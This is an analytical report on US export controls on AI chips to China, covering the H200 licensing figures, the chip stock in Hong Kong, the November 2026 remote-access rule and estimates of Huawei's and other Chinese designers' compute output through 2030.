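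The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but Nvidia cannot ship it directly to Shenzhen, because US officials still apply a presumption of denial to licences for shipments from third countries. The chips therefore travel through the United States, where the government charges a 25% tariff on them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government collects its share as an import duty.

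Congress objected early. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December. It would require the government to notify Congress of chip sales to adversaries if the chips are at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The committee approved a chip-licensing bill by Mast on 21 January by 42 votes to 2, Roll Call (2026) reported. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed it and endorsed a post arguing that it would weaken Trump's position in dealing with China.

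### Licences for 879,868 chips

The number of chips BIS had approved became public only on 19 November 2026, when Mast used a power in the export control law to release the licensing records. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips and approvals for more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number approved as 879,868.

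The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that they include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Together these make up less than a third of the total. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences. The committee also alleges that Nvidia proposed to rely on possible fronts for chip smuggling in some of its sales.

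A licence to sell the H200 does not show that a sale took place. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress on 14 July that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

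IDC does not break down by model the 678,000 accelerators Nvidia shipped to China in the first half of 2026, but that testimony implies that very few were licensed H200s. The rest must have been H20s, other weak chips that comply with the rules, or smuggled chips.

### The chips in Hong Kong

Beijing began allowing H200 imports in the summer. In July, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of the chips for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted the companies to prefer Chinese processors for inference. By 19 August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026)).

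Most of the remaining chips had to stay off the mainland. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). American export law counts Hong Kong as part of China, so a licensed chip can legally go there, but Chinese officials can still stop it from entering the mainland. Hong Kong has too little electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

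On 6 November, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland (carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). At 700 watts each, the chips would draw about 420 megawatts, not counting cooling.

The figure of 600,000 does not fit well with Nvidia's accounts. Kessler's testimony implies that nearly all of these chips arrived after mid-July. But in the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (the family that includes the H200) to China. That would be $4,000 per chip if it had sold 600,000.

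The unofficial market gives an idea of the real price. At the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price works out at roughly 250,000 yuan ($37,000) per chip, including its share of the server. At that earlier price, $2.4 billion would buy 65,000 chips, and at half that price it would buy 130,000.

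Some of the stock may have come through intermediaries, Nvidia may not yet have booked the revenue, or Reuters' sources may have been wrong. Nvidia's sales figure is the more reliable of the two, so 600,000 is best treated as an upper estimate.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Licences requested, Nvidia and AMD | 3.4 million |
| Licences granted, Nvidia and AMD | 879,868 |
| H200s reported in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
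| Chips that Nvidia's licensed sales to 25 October could represent | 65,000–130,000 |
| Reported limit on Beijing's approvals | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Reported deliveries to major internet companies | About 10,000 each |

On 17 November Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as interim chief executive a week earlier, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and expected no revenue from them in the current quarter. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. On the same day Nvidia announced a committee to oversee national security and export controls, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026). The company had political reasons to stop, but a stock of unsold or undelivered chips in Hong Kong would have been a sufficient reason by itself. By early December there were no reports that shipments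 had resumed.

### Why Beijing would refuse them

An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so 600,000 of them equal 600,000 H100e. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce about 880,000 H100e in 2026. Admitting the whole stock of H200s would therefore have added computing power equal to two-thirds of Huawei's forecast output for the year, in chips better suited to training than most Ascends. Matching their arithmetic would take about 1.2 million Ascend 950s, and more networking to connect them.

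Beijing's main concern is dependence on a supplier that Washington controls. The United States cut off H20 sales to China with little warning in April 2025, and Nvidia stopped H200 shipments in 2026 without giving a reason. A company that builds its training cluster on H200s cannot be sure of getting spare parts, replacements or the next generation of chips.

Imports would also weaken the market that Beijing is trying to guarantee for Chinese chip designers, whose largest customers would rather use CUDA. The licence conditions are probably unwelcome too, because they include testing in an American laboratory and disclosing remote users to the US government.

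The reported limits are a compromise in which Beijing lets in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserves inference for domestic suppliers. The effect shows in the price of an H200 server, which tripled in a year. Buyers who had found an adequate substitute would not pay three times as much, which undercuts James's argument that the H200 arrived too late because Chinese chips had already taken the market.

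Beijing has been less strict about weaker Nvidia products, or at least companies expect it to be. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with American rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. A card below the TPP threshold of 4,800 is worth at most 0.3 H100e, so the order could be worth as much as 900,000 H100e. Other cards in this line use graphics memory instead of HBM and have no fast scale-up link. If the 5500 is similar, it will be useful for inference but poor for training large models. The card competes directly with Huawei's 950PR.

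### How renting abroad became legal

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent computing power abroad. For example, it can send its data and code over the internet to a rented cluster in Malaysia and download the trained model, without the hardware ever entering China.

BIS had long allowed Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad. In January 2009 it issued an opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company that tried to buy advanced chips for its own data centre abroad faced a presumption of denial, but a Malaysian or American cloud provider could buy the same chips and rent them to that company. Renting also gave Chinese developers access to Blackwell chips, which they could not legally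 buy.

The rental arrangement had an advantage for Washington, because a provider can cut off a tenant's access but no one can recall a chip once it is in China. It also made smuggling easier to hide, because large shipments to South-East Asia had a legitimate explanation. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, US policymakers are scrutinising Megaspeed, which reportedly made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia for chips, some of which may have gone to China.

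### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule in force since 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries, such as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba.

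An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit is 758 H100s or 758 H200s. For B300s, it is about 220 chips, roughly three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

The limit is far below the tens of thousands of chips in a frontier training run, but 758 H100s can still train a substantial model. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s took 3.7 days to train DeepSeek-V3 on a trillion tokens. At the same speed per chip, 758 H100s would take 10 days, so they could train a similar model on 15 trillion tokens in five months. Such a model would have been a leading one at the end of 2024.

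BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several of them. Data centers are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power they offer Chinese customers from the rest. A customer could still rent small clusters at unconnected sites, which would work for inference but not for a large training run, because that needs all its chips on one network.

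The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre imports chips for European customers and later offers them to a Chinese customer above the limit, it needs a licence at that point. The rule still applies if an American chip is installed in a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for small amounts of American content is not available.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a provider that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much less so for one that already has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal could be challenged. Shipments in transit when the rule took effect have a separate grace period of about a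 month.

BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud provider can therefore keep building data centres in Malaysia, but the limit on Chinese customers still applies. The same rule tightened the checks that foundries make on chip designers.

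The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS will still have to interpret the rule, and is taking comments until 19 January. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

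In the first estimate of the rule's effect, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may move training to China and run inference abroad. This would increase demand for the H200s in Hong Kong and for Huawei's 950DT, the two training chips that Chinese companies have the best chance of getting in quantity.

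### Should the United States sell chips to China?

Supporters of selling Nvidia chips to China argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take revenue from Huawei. Huang said in 2025 that export controls had failed and had strengthened Nvidia's Chinese competitors. This account is consistent with Huawei's price increase for the 950DT and with IDC's figures, in which Nvidia's shipments to China fell in the first half of 2026 while most Chinese suppliers shipped more.

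The argument about dependence is probably the stronger one, because developers with enough Nvidia chips would do less to improve CANN. Beijing evidently takes this risk seriously, since it is keeping out chips that its own companies want.

The revenue argument is weaker while Huawei has more orders than it can fill. An H200 sold to Tencent in 2026 might lower the price of Ascend chips, but another customer would still buy the Ascend that Tencent would have bought. Beijing's limits weaken the argument further. If Chinese companies may use H200s only for training and must buy domestic chips for inference, American sales fill a gap in the domestic programme without taking its main market.

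Opponents of sales first point to the amount of computing power. If all 879,868 licensed chips were H200s, they would provide as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026. Each H200 also contains six stacks of HBM3E, a type of memory that China cannot make and that the United States bars from being sold to China separately. Licensing the H200 partly undoes that control, since 600,000 H200s contain 3.6 million stacks, nearly four times what Epoch AI expected Chinese factories to supply to Huawei in 2026.

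Mast said at a hearing in January that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell to it freely. The witnesses doubted that China was close to overtaking the United States but agreed that more American chips would help its AI and its military, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). In April, after a briefing by the CIA and other agencies, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said that the controls had increased America's advantage. The briefing was classified, so outsiders cannot check the basis for that judgement.

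Supporters of H200 sales can reply that a ban achieves little because China gets restricted chips anyway. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling, that is around a million chips, accumulated over several years. But smuggled chips are expensive. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server in October, so buyers at that price get less computing power for their money. The option of renting chips abroad was a stronger reason to doubt the ban's effect, but the November rule removes much of that option.

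The two sides also disagree about whether sales would slow China's own chip programme. Washington approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200s in early 2026, and there is no sign that Beijing cut back the programme in response. It continued to restrict imports, and in September Huawei brought its next accelerator forward. This evidence is limited, because few of the approved chips reached the mainland. But Beijing's power to block imports is itself a problem for a strategy that relies on China buying enough American chips to neglect its own.

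For 2026, the evidence favours the opponents of H200 licences. China is short of computing power, so an additional H200 mostly adds to its supply. That could change later in the decade if Chinese factories produce enough memory and logic for Huawei to start competing for customers. An imported chip would then be more likely to replace one of Huawei's Ascend chips. But by 2028 the H200 will be four years old, and the United States would have to license something much faster to win those customers back.

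## How much training compute China's chips supply

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, with a combined peak speed equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. The same analysis puts Nvidia's output at 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so the combined peak speed of Huawei's chips is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

### Huawei's output in 2026

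The estimate groups chips by the source of their memory, then adds up the groups. The H100e ratios compare each chip with the H100, using 8-bit speeds for the 950 and 16-bit speeds for the 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably low-power DRAM | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
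| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| All | – | 1.5 million | 0.59 on average | 880,000 |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is 6.6 times as fast, so it supplies about 26 times as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share would reach only 6%.

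The largest entry in the table, 750,000, is a production target that Tom's Hardware reported in spring 2026. At the time, Huawei expected full-scale shipments of the 950PR only in the second half of the year. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators from January to June, according to IDC, so it would have to ship about 930,000 from July to December to reach 1.5 million. That is a steep increase, but it is plausible because the 950PR started late.

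The next table shows what happens to the total if some of the doubtful entries turn out wrong.

| Assumption | Huawei's output (H100e) | Share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's median | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| Huawei makes only 500,000 950PRs | 750,000 | 3.3% |
| No Chinese HBM arrives in time | 760,000 | 3.3% |
| No smuggled memory in 2025 or 2026 | 720,000 | 3.1% |
| Only chips with Chinese memory of any kind | 500,000 | 2.2% |
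| Only chips with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 0.5% |

CXMT's slow start with HBM has little effect on the 2026 total, because most of the chips use foreign memory or low-power DRAM. It will affect Huawei's output much more once the foreign memory runs out. With Chinese HBM alone, Nvidia's lead would grow from 26 times to nearly 200 times.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. Epoch AI calculates that the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM have 1.4% of the bandwidth of Nvidia's 2026 output, almost three times the percentage for arithmetic. By the same method, all 1.5 million Ascends have the bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s, or nearly 6% of Nvidia's total. Bandwidth is the better measure for decode and reinforcement learning.

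*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports DeepSeek's finding that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, compared with 79% according to its specifications. If all Ascends fell short by the same proportion, the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output would fall to about 670,000 H100e.

### What the other designers add

The other Chinese designers probably add about a quarter to Huawei's total. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese suppliers will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, more than half of them Huawei's. The others would ship about 620,000 if Huawei ships 1.5 million, and at most 1.06 million if Huawei ships just over half.

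Most of these chips are slower than an Ascend. McGuire rates Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 80% of Nvidia's A100, or about 0.25 H100e. If that is typical, the other designers supply between 155,000 and 265,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of China's output of AI computing power, which implies that the other designers supply 220,000 H100e, within that range.

Morgan Stanley puts Huawei's share among Chinese suppliers at only 62%, according to *阿里腾讯百度齐交底，国产AI芯片不藏了* (俊熹, 2026). If that share applied to computing power, the other suppliers would account for about 540,000 H100 equivalents. That figure is probably too high, because a share of sales or units overweights slower chips.

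A reasonable total for all Chinese designers in 2026 is therefore about 1.1 million H100e, still less than 5% of Nvidia's output. Including Google, AMD and other American designers would widen the gap.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production ranged from 200,000 chips to more than 800,000. The US Commerce Department gave the lowest estimate in June 2025, and people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000, McGuire reports. IDC later counted about 812,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Patel and colleagues had forecast 805,000. The low estimates fit only if they count just the chips with Chinese-made logic dies.

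McGuire modelled a median case with 400,000 Ascends in 2025 and a "very aggressive" one with 800,000. The aggressive case turned out to be right about the number of chips but slightly overstated their computing power, because McGuire assumed all of them were 910Cs, while Patel and colleagues expected about 150,000 to be older, slower models. His conclusion still holds, because even the aggressive case put Huawei at only about 5% of Nvidia's output in 2025.

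For 2026 the forecasts look even further apart. The table converts them to H100e with the ratios used above.

| Forecast for 2026 | Ascends | H100e | Chips included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 | 910Cs with Chinese HBM |
| McGuire, median | 1 million | 650,000 | Half 910Cs, half 950s |
| DIGITIMES | More than 1.06 million | – | High-end chips for cloud data centres |
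| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 | All, whatever their memory |
| McGuire, aggressive | 2 million | 1.3 million | Half 910Cs, half 950s |

Patel et al. and Epoch AI agree more than their totals suggest, because Epoch AI's forecast also falls to 240,000 chips if one counts only those with Chinese HBM.

JPMorgan forecasts 800,000 to 850,000 Chinese-made logic dies of about 700 mm² for Huawei, enough for about 400,000 two-die accelerators. At the illustrative defect rate used for SMIC, those dies would take about 69,000 wafers. The Ascend 950 uses smaller dies of about 400 mm², and the same wafers would supply 3.4 million of them. After packaging losses, that is enough for almost 1.4 million Ascend 950s, more than the 1.07 million needed to meet Epoch AI's forecast.

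The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, a figure Epoch AI cites in support of its own estimate. This is limited support, because half of Epoch AI's total is itself a Huawei target. As a separate check, Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. At the 2025 average of about $9,200 per chip, $12 billion would correspond to 1.3 million chips.

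### How much of it can train models

Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are 950PRs, whose slow memory makes them poorly suited to reinforcement learning. Excluding them, Huawei's output is 750,000 chips, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. More than two-thirds of that comes from 910Cs with foreign memory, which Huawei cannot keep making.

Customers will also use many of the remaining chips to answer queries, as DeepSeek plans to do with its order of 950DTs. 俊熹 cites an IDC forecast that inference will make up more than 70% of Chinese demand for AI computing in 2027. If 30% of the better-suited chips went to training, they would supply about 150,000 H100e.

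A single large run needs only a fraction of that. Suppose a developer performs 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, about 27 times the computing DeepSeek-V3 would need to train on 15 trillion tokens. Ninety days are 7.8 million seconds, so the cluster has to deliver 1.29 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A 950DT with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second delivers 3 × 10¹⁴ at 30% utilisation. The run therefore needs about 43,000 chips, or 13% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026.

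| Run of 90 days | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations, 30% utilisation | 43,000 950DTs |
| The same at 20% utilisation | 64,000 950DTs |
| The same on 910Cs with 16-bit numbers, 30% utilisation | 55,000 910Cs |
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 30% utilisation | 214,000 950DTs |
| 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, 30% utilisation | 1.07 million 950DTs |

The assumed 30% utilization may be too high. Huawei reached 30% on about 6,000 older chips, and keeping seven times as many busy is harder. Still, a training run of 10²⁶ operations looks feasible. Meituan reportedly trained LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 accelerators, which is about the size such a run would need.

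The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese developer would need two-thirds of the year's supply of 950DTs to match it in 90 days. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued, the largest runs of mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, and matching one in 90 days would take more than three times the year's supply.

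The chips for a training run also have to be in one place, or at least on one fast network. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Chinese chips can therefore support several runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, if buyers give training priority, but probably not a single run at the current frontier.

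### Projections to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under 1 million H100e in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. That would be about eight times the equivalent figure for 2026, but only 1% of Nvidia's projected output of nearly 100 million. The forecast assumes that CXMT reaches 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2028 and that Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's.

Nvidia's lead stays so large because its chips get more arithmetic out of each gigabyte:

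| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei (Chinese HBM only) | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total arithmetic | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

While memory limits production, Huawei's faster chips will not necessarily increase the supply of training compute. The 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT performs about 10 trillion 8-bit operations a second per gigabyte of memory. The coming 960DT is twice as fast but has three times the memory, 288 gigabytes, so it performs about 7 trillion per gigabyte. Switching to the newer chip would give Huawei a third less computing power from the same memory supply. Huawei could put less memory on each chip, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC.

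The forecast predates Huawei's accelerated roadmap of September 2026. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a later summary of Epoch AI's analysis, Somala and Bye (2026) say Huawei now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, up from fourfold. Part of that improvement comes from faster low-precision arithmetic, which helps inference more than training. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia in both chip performance and total output.

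Foreign memory could raise the 2028 figure. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, it could make about 11 million H100e, equal to 11% of Nvidia's output. At $15 a gigabyte, that memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible.

Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 is much rougher. It assumes that China's memory makers reach 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, which has no published specifications, and that this chip is eight times as fast as the 950. These assumptions give 12 to 18 million H100e, at most 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. Some analysts expect only 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month, which would reduce the range to about 8 to 13 million.

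Even that range depends on SMIC's transistor density and wafer capacity. If its transistors became only 20% denser and Huawei's designs no more efficient, each 980 would need about 5,300 mm² of logic. At the defect rate used earlier, the 3 to 4.5 million chips in the higher forecast would then take roughly 80,000 to 125,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC's total advanced capacity to reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. SMIC reportedly wants 500,000 by 2030 and could supply the chips if it came anywhere near that goal. Still, 12 to 18 million H100e is best read as an upper estimate.

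Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors in November that AI computing may be scarcest in China in 2027 and 2028, 俊熹 reports. Chip production will grow in those years, so Wu must expect demand to grow faster.

### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Chinese models trail American ones by much less than one would expect from these figures. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. Both comparisons exclude unreleased American models.

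If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 25-fold difference equals a two-year gap. A gap of three to seven months corresponds to a difference of only about 1.5 to 2.5 times. Most of this mismatch arises because developers do not train only on one year's output from one national chip company.

China's existing stock of foreign chips is the best-documented part of that explanation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold by the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. IDC counted about 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped to China in 2025, though many were weak models such as the H20. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling added the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000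 of these, which is good evidence that smuggling occurred, but its scale remains uncertain.

This stock also includes Huawei's older chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that the dies TSMC made for Huawei are equivalent to about 1 million H100s, more than Huawei's expected output in 2026.

Chinese developers also rent chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that limits on overseas computing would lengthen the training of the company's next Hunyuan model, 俊熹 reports. This is good evidence that at least one leading developer relies on rented chips for training. The total rented is unknown, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* narrows it only to between 670,000 and 9 million H100e.

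ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up domestic, imported, smuggled and rented chips to get a total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk article estimated demand instead of supply and got almost the same number, though its author warns that the two estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. If the estimate is right, China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, so the rest of the world has about seven times as much. At fivefold growth a year, a sevenfold difference equals about 14 months of growth.

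American computing power is also divided among many users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, about as much as ChinaTalk's total for all of China. A Chinese lab has far less than OpenAI, but the gap between two developers depends on both how many chips each country has and how it divides them.

Efficient training explains some of the remaining gap. DeepSeek's published figures for V3 show that a Chinese developer could train a leading model of its time with less than 4 × 10²⁴ operations. It is less certain that the chip shortage caused such advances. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that it probably did, but its main evidence is that the two coincided. American developers can also adopt methods that Chinese labs publish and run them on more chips, so efficiency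 gives a lasting advantage only where the methods stay secret.

The remaining explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can reproduce some of the results of an expensive training run at a small fraction of the cost. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this in early 2025, and any developer with access to an American model could attempt it. But no public measurement separates the effect of distillation from that of better training methods, and of the four explanations, distillation has the weakest evidence for how much of the gap it closes.
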